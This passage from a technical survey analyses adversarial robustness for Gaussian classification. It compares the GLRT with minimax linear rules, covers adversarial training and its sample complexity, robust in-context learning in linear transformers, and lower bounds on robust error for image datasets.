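Under weak attacks, the GLRT gains much more on the minimax rule in the first setting than it does here. The paper's explanation is that the GLRT uses coordinates smaller than the budget but larger than the actual shift. At low noise, the condition is stricter, and a coordinate must be larger than the midpoint between the actual shift and the budget, because the wrong class has an unexplained residual only if 2μ − κ exceeds ε. The 0.9 coordinates meet this condition for any shift below 0.8, close to where the GLRT loses its lead. The 0.5 coordinates never meet it, even without an attack,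 and contribute only when noise pushes their residuals past the budget.

### Does the GLRT approach the minimax rule?

According to the journal paper's abstract, the GLRT's performance approaches that of the minimax rule as the data's dimension increases. Puranik and colleagues also state that the GLRT's error falls exponentially with the number of coordinates, "irrespective of the SNR requirements" (SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio). The first setting contradicts both statements. If the noise stays at 1 and one coordinate in ten stays at 1.1, with the others at 0.9, the average difference in costs is about −0.10 per coordinate, so adding coordinates makes the wrong decision more certain.

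| Number of coordinates | GLRT under full attack | Minimax rule under full attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62% | 44% |
| 200 | 83% | 33% |
| 2,000 | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| 20,000 | nearly 100% | 0.0004% |

These are calculations from the two error formulas. The central limit theorem holds, so the sum does become normal. But an exponentially small error also requires the sum to have a positive mean, and Lindeberg's condition does not restrict the sign of the mean.

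In one experiment, Puranik and colleagues increase the number of coordinates, setting 30% of them to 1.1 and the rest to 0.9. For each dimension, they search for the noise level at which the GLRT's true error is about 1.3%, or about 0.23% in a second run, and check whether the normal approximation predicts it. The prediction improves as the dimension grows. Because they readjust the noise each time to keep the GLRT's error near its target, the experiment doesn't show how that error changes with dimension. In the full-attack runs, the required noise level settles near 0.29, and at that level the minimax rule's error tends to zero.

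The paper's conclusion is more careful, claiming equal asymptotic performance only at a high signal-to-noise ratio. This makes sense because the penalty from weak coordinates shrinks with σ², while the contribution of strong ones does not. The requirement can be severe. With the proportions of the first setting, the noise has to fall from 1 to about 0.1 before the GLRT does better than chance in high dimension.

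Even then, the ratio of the two rules' error rates need not approach 1. In the ten-coordinate example, let A = 1/σ be the quantity inside Q in the minimax error, and let V be the total penalty from the nine weak coordinates, measured in units of σ². By the calculation above, the GLRT errs when a standard normal variable falls below −A + V/(4A), while the minimax rule errs when it falls below −A. These thresholds converge as the noise shrinks and A grows, but the normal tail is so steep there that the small remaining difference multiplies the error by about exp(V/4). Averaged over the noise, each weak coordinate contributes a factor of (1 + √2)/2, about 1.21, so the nine together make the GLRT's error rate about 5.4 times the minimax rule's.

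As the noise goes to zero, both errors vanish at the same exponential rate in 1/σ², but the GLRT's error is about 4 times the minimax error at a noise level of 0.5, 4.9 times at 0.25, and 5.4 times in the limit. With 18 weak coordinates instead of nine, the limiting ratio would be about 30.

### The charge of pessimism

Puranik and colleagues argue that a defender should care about more than robust error. A defender who doesn't know the adversary's real budget will overestimate it, so most attacks will be weaker than the design assumes. They therefore call the minimax rule too pessimistic. The GLRT estimates the shift from the observation, so it can adapt when the shift is small.

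The minimax rule is designed to guard against the worst case, and no other rule offers as good a guarantee. The value of that guarantee depends on how often the worst case occurs. Suppose that some observations are attacked at full strength and the rest are not attacked at all. In the ten-coordinate example, the minimax rule has the lower overall error once more than about one observation in 2,800 is attacked. In the first setting, the GLRT has the lower error until about a quarter of the observations are attacked. The charge that the minimax rule is too pessimistic is therefore fair for templates with many coordinates just below the budget, but rather weak for the ten-coordinate example.

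A simpler way to make the minimax rule less pessimistic is to design it for a smaller budget, as in the earlier example with 0.25. The table compares the GLRT designed for a budget of 1 with the minimax rule designed for a budget of 0.42, again in the ten-coordinate example.

| Actual shift | GLRT, budget 1 | Minimax rule, budget 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0007% | 0.0005% |
| 0.25 | 0.015% | 0.011% |
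| 0.5 | 0.16% | 0.15% |
| 0.75 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9% | 6.3% |

The linear rule is better at every shift in the table. It is also better at all four shifts listed for the first setting when its design budget is 0.75, with errors of 0.004%, 3.1%, 21% and 60%. Unequal design budgets are acceptable here because the aim is to find which rule offers the better compromise, though they would make a comparison of robust error at a budget of 1 unfair. An observer who knows the template can compute such error curves in advance and use them to choose a budget without knowing the actual shift.

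Two examples don't prove that a linear rule can always do this, but they suggest that estimating the shift contributes less to the GLRT's good results under weak attacks than Puranik and colleagues suppose. Much of the benefit comes from giving some weight to coordinates that the minimax rule for the full budget ignores, which a linear rule can also do.

### Correlated and Laplace noise

The better argument for the GLRT is that it can be formulated for problems where the minimax rule is unknown, because it requires only a probability model for each class and a way to find the most likely shift.

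With correlated Gaussian noise, the minimax rule is known but the worst attack on the GLRT is not, so Puranik and colleagues estimated the GLRT's robust error by simulation, searching for a successful shift for each draw of the noise. Their optimiser could miss one, so the estimate is only a lower bound, which they checked with a grid search. The template was (2, 0.5), the budget 1, and the noise covariance a multiple c of a matrix with variances 0.25 and 0.75 and covariance 0.35. They report that the GLRT's robust error was comparable with the optimum. The optimum here works out as Q(2/√c), and the adversary achieves it by lowering the first coordinate's mean from 2 to 1 and raising the second's from 0.5 to 1.4. As in the earlier example with correlated noise, the second coordinate then provides no information beyond the first.

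They also tried Laplace noise, whose density falls off as exp(−|x|/b) and so produces more outliers than Gaussian noise. The best shift under each class stays the same, but the l1 norm of the shrunk residual replaces its squared length. They only conjectured that the full shift against the signs is the worst attack here, and supported the conjecture with a grid search in two dimensions. The convexity argument proves it, because the absolute value of g(r) is convex, like its square.

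The Laplace experiment has no minimax benchmark. Puranik and colleagues compared the GLRT with the maximum likelihood rule, which ignores the attack. Such a comparison can show that a defence helps, but not how much it could still be improved.

### Three classes and the pairwise rule

The GLRT applies unchanged to three or more classes. It computes a cost for each class and chooses the class with the lowest cost. For comparison, Puranik and colleagues built a *pairwise robust linear classifier* from two-class minimax rules. It runs the minimax test on every pair of classes and chooses a class only if every test involving that class selects it. If no class meets this condition, the outcome counts as an error.

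The pairwise rule is not minimax, as they acknowledge, and counting undecided cases as errors puts it at a further disadvantage, since guessing in those cases could only lower its robust error. An example from Dobriban and colleagues, with classes at −2, 0 and 2, noise of 1 and a budget of 0.5, shows a more basic weakness. If the classes are equally common, the pairwise rule has thresholds at −1 and 1 and a robust error of 41%, while a rule that never chooses the middle class has a robust error of 38%. The GLRT has the same thresholds here, so it is not minimax for three classes either.

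The worst attack is also harder to find, because the adversary has to decide which wrong class to aim for. If it can see the noise, it can try, for each wrong class, the full shift that is worst in the two-class problem. No other allowed shift lowers that class's cost further relative to the true class's, so if all these attempts fail, every attack will. Against the pairwise rule, the adversary only has to make the true class lose one test.

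A noise-agnostic adversary must choose its shift without seeing the noise. Puranik and colleagues suggest aiming for the class that causes the most errors in a two-class test, which gives nearly the worst attack at high signal-to-noise ratios. For the GLRT, this is the class with the shortest shrunk half-difference between its mean and the true one, which need not be the nearest class. In a two-dimensional example with noise variance 0.1 and a budget of 1, the true mean is (0, 0) and the others are (2.5, 0.25) and (−1.75, −2.25). The first of these is nearer, but its shrunk half-difference has length 0.25, against 0.125 for the other. The recommended attack, a shift of −1 in both coordinates, matched the worst attack they found for the GLRT by trying all allowed shifts. For the pairwise rule, the worst direction differed from the recommended one at this noise level and matched it only when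 the noise was weaker.

Their main three-class test has 20 coordinates, a budget of 1 and the same noise variance of 0.1. The means are as follows.

| Class | First coordinates | Remaining coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 in three | 1 in seventeen |
| 1 | −2.1 in two | 0.9 in eighteen |
| 2 | −1.8 in four | 1.75 in sixteen |

Puranik and colleagues say they chose these numbers to combine two effects already seen with two classes, namely that the clean rule collapses under strong attacks and that the GLRT outperforms minimax tests under weak ones. Both effects appeared in the results. Noise-aware and noise-agnostic adversaries did about equally well, as expected when the noise is this weak and most errors involve a single rival class.

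A lower limit on the three-class error can be derived from classes 0 and 1, though the paper doesn't compute it. These classes have only two coordinates whose half-difference exceeds the budget, and those exceed it by just 0.05, so the optimal robust error for telling the two classes apart is about 41%. A third possible answer can't make that task easier. If the three classes are equally common, every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least two thirds of 41%, or about 27%. A large part of the error under the full attack would thus remain under any defence, though this limit doesn't identify the best three-class rule.

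## Learning the minimax rule from data, 2018 to 2026

The comparisons so far assume that the observer knows the template. In machine learning, the observer usually has only labelled examples and must fit a classifier to them. The standard way to make the classifier robust is adversarial training, which perturbs each example to raise its loss and fits the classifier to the perturbed examples. With Gaussian classes, we can check whether adversarial training finds the minimax rule and how many examples it needs.

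### Adversarial training with unlimited data

Let the label y be 1 for the plus class and −1 for the minus class. A linear classifier with weights w has the margin y w·x on an example x, which is positive when the classifier is correct. The number of errors changes in jumps as w varies, which makes it hard to minimise, so training uses a surrogate loss, a smoother function ℓ that decreases as the margin grows. Common choices are the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−margin)), and the hinge loss, which is 1 − margin up to a margin of 1 and zero beyond it.

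For a neural network, the search for the worst perturbation of an example is only approximate. For a linear classifier it is exact. The worst shift lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ whatever the example is, so adversarial training minimises the average of

ℓ( y w·x − ε‖w‖₁ )

With Gaussian classes, the reduced margin is Gaussian, with mean w·μ − ε‖w‖₁ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. When ‖w‖₂ is fixed, only the mean varies, and the average of a decreasing loss is lowest where the mean is highest. By the proof of the minimax rule, this happens when w points in the direction of g(μ). Minimizing any decreasing loss therefore gives the same direction as minimizing the error count, provided that the budget ε is smaller than the template's largest coordinate.

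In the ten-coordinate example, adversarial training with a budget of 1 therefore puts all the weight on the first coordinate. Ordinary training leads to the clean rule, whose robust error stays at 58% however much data there is.

Dobriban and colleagues prove this for strictly decreasing losses and any norm-bounded attack, when the threshold is fixed at zero. They warn that a loss with a flat part, such as the hinge loss, may have other minimisers. Gaussian noise rules this out at a fixed length, because some margins always fall on the sloping part.

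They also state, incorrectly, that a convex loss leads to a threshold of zero even when one class is more common. Ordinary logistic regression without an attack is a counterexample. If 90% of the observations come from the plus class, the best fit includes a constant of ln 9 in favour of that class. The proof treats the average label as zero, which is correct only when the classes are equally common.

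For the logistic loss, the true result is better than the stated one. Under the attack that erases small coordinates, the data look like two Gaussian classes with template g(μ). No classifier can have a lower average logistic loss on these data than the one that computes the true log-odds,

2 g(μ)·x / σ² − q

where q is the logarithm of the prior odds of minus against plus. The erasing attack is also the worst attack on this classifier, so the classifier minimises the adversarial loss. Its sign gives the minimax rule, with the correct threshold for unequal classes. Nothing in this argument requires the competing classifiers to be linear. A neural network trained on unlimited data, with an exact search for the worst perturbation, would have to learn the same linear function.

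If the budget exceeds the template's largest coordinate, no weights give a positive average margin under attack. A convex loss is then lowest when all the weights are zero, so training produces a classifier that ignores its input.

### From examples to weights

With n examples, adversarial training minimises the same expression averaged over the sample. If the loss is convex, so is this average, and standard methods find its minimum efficiently. The solution usually has no formula, but Dobriban and colleagues give one for the simplest loss, the negative of the margin, with the length of w limited to 1. The average loss is then −(w·μ̂ − ε‖w‖₁), where μ̂ is the sample mean of yx. This has the same form as before with μ̂ in place of μ, so the best weights are proportional to g(μ̂).

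In this case adversarial training amounts to estimating the template by the sample mean and shrinking the estimate. This is called a plug-in rule because it replaces the true value in the formula with an estimate.

### How many examples a low-noise problem needs

Schmidt and colleagues also bounded the number of examples that robust learning needs in their Gaussian model. Bhagoji and colleagues restate their bounds in units where the noise has standard deviation 1. Nature draws each coordinate of the template from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/m, where m is proportional to √d. In this regime a single labelled example can be enough for an accurate classifier without an attack. Up to constants, the number of examples needed for robust classification lies between

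ε²d / log d and ε²d

If the budget is a fixed fraction of the typical coordinate, ε² falls in proportion to 1/√d, so the upper bound grows as √d.

The lower bound counts only training sets after which the adversary can make the two classes identical, and ignores those after which the classes are distinguishable but hard to tell apart. Bhagoji and colleagues include both and derive the lowest error that any learning method can reach. Their Theorem 3 gives it as

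lowest average robust error = Pr( V ∈ S(ρ, ερ) ), with ρ² = m(m + n)/n

V is a vector of d + 1 independent standard normal variables. The first d entries represent the learner's estimate of the template multiplied by ρ, and the last represents the noise in the new observation. V belongs to the set S when moving each of the first d entries towards zero by ερ gives a vector whose length is at most ρ times the last entry.

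After n examples, the learner's best estimate m̂ of the template is the sum of the vectors yx divided by m + n. Each coordinate of m̂ has standard deviation 1/ρ over all possible templates and training sets. The learner's best rule is the minimax rule with m̂ as the template, so the lowest error, which the formula gives, is the average of Q(‖g(m̂)‖₂) over training sets.

The proof incorrectly gives the new observation a variance of 1 around m̂. Uncertainty about the template raises the variance to 1 + 1/(m + n), so the quantity inside Q should be divided by the square root of this number. The difference is negligible in the low-noise regime.

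The table shows values calculated from the corrected formula for 10,000 coordinates, m = 100 and a budget of 0.05. A typical coordinate of the template then has size 0.1. The second and third columns are for the same classifier, which uses the unshrunk sample mean as its weights.

| Labelled examples | Sample mean, no attack | Sample mean, under attack | Lowest possible robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
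| 1 | 16% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 96% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.13% | 83% | 30% |
| 20 | 0.002% | 46% | 11% |
| 50 | under 0.000001% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 100 | under 0.000001% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Ten examples are plenty for a classifier that faces no attack, but every method trained on ten examples still has a robust error of at least 30%. This error is due entirely to the lack of data, since an observer who knew the template would have a robust error below one in a billion.

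For a budget that is a fixed fraction of the typical coordinate, the exact formula also shows that the lower bound is closer to the truth. The change from chance to success comes at about ε²m²/log d examples, which is the order of the lower bound. The unshrunk sample mean, which Schmidt and colleagues used for their upper bound, needs a number of order ε²d. Shrinking the estimate reduces the number needed by a logarithmic factor. Among thousands of estimated coordinates, the largest exceed the budget with far fewer examples than the typical one needs, and a rule that keeps only the largest can use them at that point.

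Unlabelled observations can make up for much of the shortage of labelled examples. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, credit this finding to three groups working in 2019. It probably works here because a classifier fitted to ten labelled examples is wrong only about 0.13% of the time without an attack, as the table shows. That classifier can label thousands of further unattacked observations almost perfectly, and the learner can then estimate the template from all of them.

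### The excess error for a fixed template

A learner may have no reason to believe that the template came from a Gaussian distribution, so Dan and colleagues drop that assumption and treat the template as fixed but unknown. They measure a method by its excess error, which is the robust error of the fitted classifier minus the optimal robust error.

Their method is a plug-in rule for any covariance matrix and any convex, symmetric attack budget. It computes the sample mean μ̂ and the sample covariance Σ̂, then finds the allowed shift ẑ that brings μ̂ closest to zero, with distance adjusted for the noise covariance. The weights are Σ̂⁻¹(μ̂ − ẑ). For white noise of known variance and an l-infinity budget, the weights are again g(μ̂).

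Let r = 2‖g(μ)‖₂/σ, the distance between the two class means after the least favourable attack, in units of the noise. (The paper defines r for general noise and calls it the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio.) The optimal robust error is Q(r/2). Dan and colleagues prove that, for large samples and up to a constant,

excess error ≤ exp(−r²/8) · r · d/n

They also prove that no method can do much better across all problems with the same r. The lower bound has the same d/n factor, and the remaining factors differ only in terms that matter less than exp(−r²/8) when r is large. The proof uses the erasing attack again, this time to turn the robust learning problem into ordinary learning with template g(μ), for which statisticians already had a lower bound.

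The excess error falls as 1/n, although the error in the estimated template falls only as 1/√n. The robust error is almost flat near the best weights, so a small mistake in the weights increases it roughly in proportion to the square of the mistake.

To measure how much robustness slows learning, Dan and colleagues compare exp(−r²/8) with the same factor for the problem without an attack. The ratio is exp((‖μ‖₂² − ‖g(μ)‖₂²)/2σ²), though their printed formula has the sign in the exponent reversed. In the ten-coordinate example, the ratio is about 36,000. But the optimal error is about 79,000 times higher under attack, so the excess error is no larger a share of the optimal error than it is without the attack.

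The rate of Dan and colleagues is consistent with the table, where robust learning needs more examples, because the two results describe different stages of learning. The rate applies when the sample is large compared with the dimension and the learner is refining an estimate that is already good. The table has at most 100 examples for 10,000 coordinates. At that stage, the clean problem has so much more signal than it needs that even a very poor estimate is enough, but the adversary can still erase most of the signal the estimate captures.

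### Coordinates close to the budget

A learner has to decide which coordinates exceed the budget ε by estimating them from n examples, with a standard error of σ/√n for each coordinate. To tell whether a coordinate of size a is above or below ε, the learner needs a standard error that is small compared with the gap between a and ε. The number of examples required is therefore proportional to σ²/(a − ε)² and quadruples when the gap halves.

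The twenty-coordinate setting of Puranik and colleagues, with a budget and noise of 1, is a hard case of this kind because every coordinate is only 0.1 above or below the budget. After 100 examples, the standard error is also 0.1. Each of the 18 coordinates below the budget has a 16% chance of receiving some weight, so about three of them do. The plug-in rule's robust error averages about 49%, compared with an optimum of 44%. With 400 examples, it falls to about 45%.

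If a coordinate lies exactly at the budget, its estimate exceeds the budget about half the time, whatever the sample size. Dan and colleagues simulated such a problem. In one version, the first of 50 coordinates is 1.1 and the other 49 are 0.1, equal to the budget, with noise of 1.

Yet their method's excess error tends to zero, because the weight mistakenly given to such a coordinate shrinks as 1/√n. For a learner who knows that the noise is white, the plug-in rule's average robust error is about 22% with 50 examples and 16.6% with 400, compared with an optimum of 15.9%. In the simulation, the excess error of the unshrunk sample mean levels off above zero, and the formula for linear rules gives a limiting robust error of 19.9% in this white-noise version.

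Misestimating a coordinate slightly below the budget also does little harm. Suppose its estimate is too high by δ and so exceeds the budget. Its weight is then δ − (ε − a), and under attack each unit of weight lowers the average margin by ε − a. The resulting loss in margin is the product of these two numbers, which is at most δ²/4. But a template with many borderline coordinates can produce thousands of these errors, and their total grows as d/n, like the bound of Dan and colleagues.

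### When more data hurts

Dobriban and colleagues cite earlier findings that, for Gaussian and Bernoulli data, more training data may widen the gap between a robustly trained classifier's error with and without an attack. They checked this in simulations with a mean that had five coordinates of 0.5 and noise with standard deviation 1. As the sample grew, the gap became large when the loss was minus the margin but shrank with the hinge loss. They take this as evidence that the choice of loss matters.

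A classifier can improve even as the gap between its errors with and without an attack widens. With a budget of 0.2 in the same problem, a classifier that uses one coordinate has an error of 31% without an attack and 38% with one, a gap of 7 percentage points. If more data lead the learner to use all five coordinates equally, the errors fall to 13% and 25%, but the gap grows to 12 points. For a budget below 0.5, the difference in gap between the two losses disappears with unlimited data, because both losses then lead to the same direction.

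More data can increase the error on unattacked observations when the budget exceeds every coordinate of the template, as it does when raised to 0.75. With ten examples, the plug-in rule overestimates at least one coordinate enough to give it a positive weight in about 70% of training sets. The resulting classifiers are of some use on unattacked observations, and the average error over all training sets is about 35%, counting a classifier with zero weights as a coin toss. With 100 examples, the estimates are more accurate, so nearly all training sets give zero weights and the average error without an attack rises to 49%.

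The extra data lower the robust error, which training is meant to reduce, but raise the standard error, which it ignores. A classifier that relies on one coordinate errs 60% of the time under this attack, so random guessing does better.

### Transformers that learn from examples in the prompt

All these methods fit a new classifier for each problem. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, can instead use labelled examples in its input to classify a new observation without changing its parameters. This is called in-context learning. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) asks whether a transformer trained once against attacks can reach the optimal robust error on new Gaussian problems.

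The attack in this work has an l2 budget. The adversary may move the new observation by a vector of length at most ε√d and may not touch the labelled examples. In a problem with template μ and noise covariance Σ, the optimal weights are

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where I is the identity matrix and τ is chosen so that τ times the length of these weights equals the attack radius. This is the minimax rule for correlated noise and an l2 budget in another form, and Kumano credits closely related versions to Bhagoji and colleagues and to Dan and colleagues. Without an attack τ is zero and the weights are those of the clean rule. As the attack grows, τ rises and the weights turn towards the template itself.

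For example, let the template be (2, 0.5), with noise variances of 1 and 0.01, and let the attack radius be 1. The clean rule weights the coordinates in the ratio 1 to 25 because the second has much less noise. Its error is about 4 in 100 million without an attack and almost 100% with one. Here τ is about 0.77, and the optimal weights are in the ratio 1.8 to 1. They give an error of 1.1% without an attack and 13% with one.

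Kumano's theorem covers linear transformers, a simplified design common in theoretical work, which lacks the softmax function that ordinary transformers use to weigh their inputs. It makes several assumptions:

- All tasks share one mean vector and one noise covariance, and differ only by a random rotation of the coordinate axes.
- The attack radius is smaller than the length of the template.
- The number of layers is at least k, the number of different noise variances among the directions in which the template has a component.
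- Training finds the parameters with the lowest adversarial loss, among parameters of limited size, for a smooth and strictly convex loss such as the logistic loss.

With T training tasks and N labelled examples per task, the excess robust error on any rotated task is then at most of order 1/√T + 1/N, with high probability. The constant may depend on the dimension, the template and the covariance. A separate result on gradient-based training covers only two layers, k of at most 2, and a single trained matrix.

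The condition on depth arises because L layers can use the examples to build weights from the first L terms of the sequence μ, Σμ, Σ²μ, …, and the optimal weights need k terms. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In a simulation with 100 coordinates and k = 10, a ten-layer transformer essentially reached the optimal robust error, and a two-layer one came close. Both models had 100,000 labelled examples per task, far more than the number of coordinates.

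Ordinary training fails to reach the optimum even with unlimited tasks and examples, but only when k is at least 2. For white noise, k = 1 and the clean rule is already minimax under an l2 attack, so adversarial training brings no benefit in the limit. The benefit that Kumano proves therefore requires noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

Robust in-context learning can also need more examples. Kumano shows that, under further conditions, reaching a given excess error takes one example per task when there is no attack and a number proportional to √d when there is an attack. This resembles the finding of Schmidt and colleagues.

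The theorem does not extend to l-infinity attacks. Rotating the axes preserves a shift's length but can change its largest coordinate, so each rotated task would need its own set of coordinates to drop. With white noise and unlimited examples, a linear transformer computes weights that are polynomials in the coordinates of the task's template. The minimax rule gives zero weight to any template coordinate between −ε and ε. A polynomial that is zero whenever a coordinate of the rotated template lies in that range is zero for every rotated template, so a linear transformer with a fixed number of layers can approximate the l-infinity rule but can't match it exactly on every task.

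## Lowest possible error on image datasets, 2019 to 2026

Nobody knows the probability distribution of cat photographs, so the Gaussian method of shrinking a template does not apply, and there is no formula for the optimal robust error. Bhagoji and colleagues instead treated a finite collection of labelled images as the whole distribution, with every image equally likely. Calculating the transport cost in their theorem then becomes a counting problem that a computer can solve exactly.

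### Matching images that an attack can confuse

The method starts with equal numbers of images from two classes and has four steps.

1. Measure the distance between every image of one class and every image of the other, in the norm that limits the attack.
2. Join two images if they are at most 2ε apart, so that the adversary can move both to the same point.
3. Find a maximum matching, which is the largest set of joined pairs in which no image appears twice.
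4. Divide the number of pairs by the total number of images.

The result is the lowest robust error any classifier can have on this collection, as in the earlier example with six observations on a line.

As a toy case, take three 3s (a, b and c) and three 7s (p, q and r) with these distances:

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| b | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| c | 8 | 10 | 11 |

With a budget of 3, the method joins images up to 6 apart: a–p, a–q and b–p. Pairing a with q and b with p gives two pairs, so the lowest possible error is 2/6. A classifier attains it by accepting errors on a and p, because the adversary can't confuse any of the other four images with each other. Pairing the two closest images, a and p, first would give only one pair, because b and q would have no partners left.

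Raising the budget to 4 adds only the join c–p. The error stays at 2/6, since accepting errors on a and p still removes every conflict. Raising it to 4.5 adds the joins a–r and b–q. The six images can then be split into three joined pairs (a–r, b–q and c–p), so no classifier can have an error below 3/6.

### The experiments of 2019

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to classes 3 and 7 of three standard datasets: the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They used 2,000 training images from each class and limited the l2 norm of the adversary's changes to each image.

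For comparison, they adversarially trained a small convolutional network on each of the first two datasets and a larger network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The networks reached accuracies of 99.9% and 97% without an attack. They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps that raise the loss and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. This search can miss a successful attack, so the networks' true robust error may be higher than measured.

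Even the measured errors were above the bound, and the gap grew with the budget, most of all on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. A budget of 1.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that at these budgets the adversary moves much of the data close to the decision boundary. But although training failed at the smallest budget on CIFAR-10, the adversary needs by far the largest budget there to force every classifier down to chance, so images that no classifier could separate can't explain the failure.

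For l-infinity attacks, the bound was zero at almost every budget. Two images are joined only if they differ by at most 2ε in every pixel, so a single pixel that is black in one and white in the other prevents this until ε reaches 0.5. At that budget, the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the bound stayed at or near zero for budgets below 0.5. On CIFAR-10, it rose above zero only at budgets over 0.2, while the defences of the time had achieved robust classification only up to 0.1.

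### Why a sample can look easier than it is

The main objection to these bounds is that a finite sample may be perfectly separable even if no learner could find a rule that works on new images. The method can then be badly misleading. As an extreme case, suppose both classes consist of pure Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in each of 3,072 coordinates. The two classes have the same distribution, so every classifier errs half the time, even without an attack.

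With 2,000 observations drawn from each class, there are 4 million pairs, and even the closest pair differs by about 4 in some coordinate. The matching method with an l-infinity budget therefore gives a bound of zero until the budget reaches about 2, which is twice the standard deviation of the noise. The classifier that attains zero error memorises a small region around each observation and is useless for anything else.

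A fixed classifier's average error over random samples equals its error on the full distribution. The matching method picks the best classifier for each sample after the sample has been drawn, so its average result cannot be higher than the true optimum. A clearly positive bound is therefore evidence that the full problem is hard, but a bound of zero does not show whether it is hard or easy.

The bound and the networks' errors were both computed on the same training images, so the gap between them measures how far the networks fell short of memorising those images robustly. Closing the gap need not help with new images, as the CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues showed.

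### Gaussian clouds around the images

Pydi and Jog ran similar calculations for classes 3 and 5 of the same three datasets and of SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For CIFAR-10, where these classes are cats and dogs, the l-infinity bound was still zero at a budget of 40/255, or about 0.16. They thought it unreasonable to expect a classifier to be perfectly robust against strong attacks, and looked for a bound that would reflect this.

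Their answer was to replace each image with a Gaussian cloud centred on it, so that the two classes overlap. They first match the images as before and then apply the known result for two Gaussians to each matched pair. Under an l2 attack, a pair at distance D with clouds of standard deviation s contributes an error of

Q( (D/2 − ε) / s )

or one half if the budget exceeds D/2. The average over all pairs is a lower bound on the robust error for the smoothed data. For CIFAR-10 at an l2 budget of 3, this raised the bound from 0 to 25%, with s set to half the mean distance between images of the two classes.

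The drawback is that the bound now depends on the width of the clouds, which is very large. Suppose every matched pair is 18 apart, so that s is 9. At a budget of 3, the formula gives 25%, the same as the reported value. But it gives Q(1), about 16%, even with no attack, so most of the bound in this case comes from the smoothing.

The clouds also spread in all 3,072 directions at once, while the distance D is a total over all of them. Setting s to half the mean distance therefore adds noise to each colour value about 28 times as large as the typical difference between a cat picture and a dog picture in that value, which would make any image unrecognisable. With a more realistic s of 0.25, which is still very visible noise, the pair in the example would contribute Q(24), which is effectively zero.

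Pydi and Jog motivate the clouds with a common training technique that adds Gaussian noise to images. They conclude that no algorithm, even one trained with such noise, can have an error below 25% at this budget. This bound applies to error on the noisy images but not on the original ones, so the objection about finite samples remains largely unanswered.

### More than two classes

Considering only pairs of images is not enough with three or more classes, as the earlier triangle example showed. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) replaces the matching with a linear programme. Each image has a number q, the probability that a possibly randomised classifier gets it right under the worst attack. If the adversary can move several images from different classes to one point, their values of q can't add up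 to more than 1, because the probabilities of the classifier's answers at that point add up to 1. The programme finds the highest average q within these limits, and the optimal robust error is 1 minus that average.

For the triangle, the best solution is q = 1/2 for each image, which gives the same error of 1/2 as before. If all three images can reach a common point, the three values add up to at most 1 and the error rises to 2/3. (The paper's general formulas for these two cases give the accuracy but label it as the loss.)

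Dai and colleagues tested the programme on 1,000 points from each of three Gaussian classes in the plane, with means at distance 3 from the origin. A simple rule that divides the plane into three sectors matched the optimum up to a budget of about 2.5 with noise variance 0.05, and up to about 2.3 with variance 0.5. If the means are evenly spaced, they are 5.2 apart, so an adversary needs a budget of 2.6 to bring two of them together and 3 to bring all three together. Randomised answers help between those two budgets. The sample bound works well here because 1,000 points fill a region of the plane quite densely, which no realistic number of images can do in 3,072 dimensions.

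On images, Dai and colleagues used l2 attacks and 1,000 training examples per class. They trained a large network to classify planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Its error did not fall much below 60% at an attack budget where the lowest possible error is close to zero. A classifier that always gives the same answer would have an error of 67%. Larger networks helped a little at small budgets and not at all at larger ones. The gap between the network's error and the lowest possible error was much larger than the gaps reported for two classes. Dai and colleagues concluded that current training methods have more trouble fitting the training data when there are more classes.

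With all ten classes and the full training sets, the programme is too large to solve, so the lower bound comes from a smaller programme that keeps only the limits on small groups of images. Dropping limits can only make the classifier's task easier, so the bound is still valid. It is also the exact lowest error in a slightly different game, in which the adversary must give the classifier a shortlist of classes that includes the true one.

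Considering only pairs of conflicting images seems to lose little. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, including about 3 million conflicting groups of three images and 10 million groups of four did not change the bound. A limit on a group of three matters only if the solution based on pairs gives the three images values that add up to more than 1, such as 1/2 each. It has no effect if that solution assigns 1 to one image and 0 to the other two. In the three-class problems, groups of three made a difference only once the optimal error exceeded about 40%.

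To check how tight the lower bounds were, Dai and colleagues derived an upper bound from a set of images that an adversary can't make indistinguishable from each other. A classifier can get all of these right, so the optimal error is at most the share of images outside the set. The two bounds were nearly equal at the small budgets common in practice. The upper bound rose sharply from a budget of 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, and the optimal error is less certain at these larger budgets. A method that needs less computation, which combines the optimal errors for all pairs of classes, gave a much looser lower bound.

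They also looked up the best certified models on a public leaderboard. A model is certified on an image if a proof shows that no attack within the budget changes the model's answer.

| Dataset | l2 budget | Error of the best certified model | Lowest possible error on the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | 0 |
| MNIST | 2 | 44% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 60% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 80% | 0 |

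The last two columns are not quite comparable. Certified models are usually evaluated on test images, while the bound is for training images. Certified error also counts every image for which the proof fails, even if no successful attack exists. The comparison with TRADES is more direct because the bound and the TRADES error are for the same images.

### The same bounds from optimal transport

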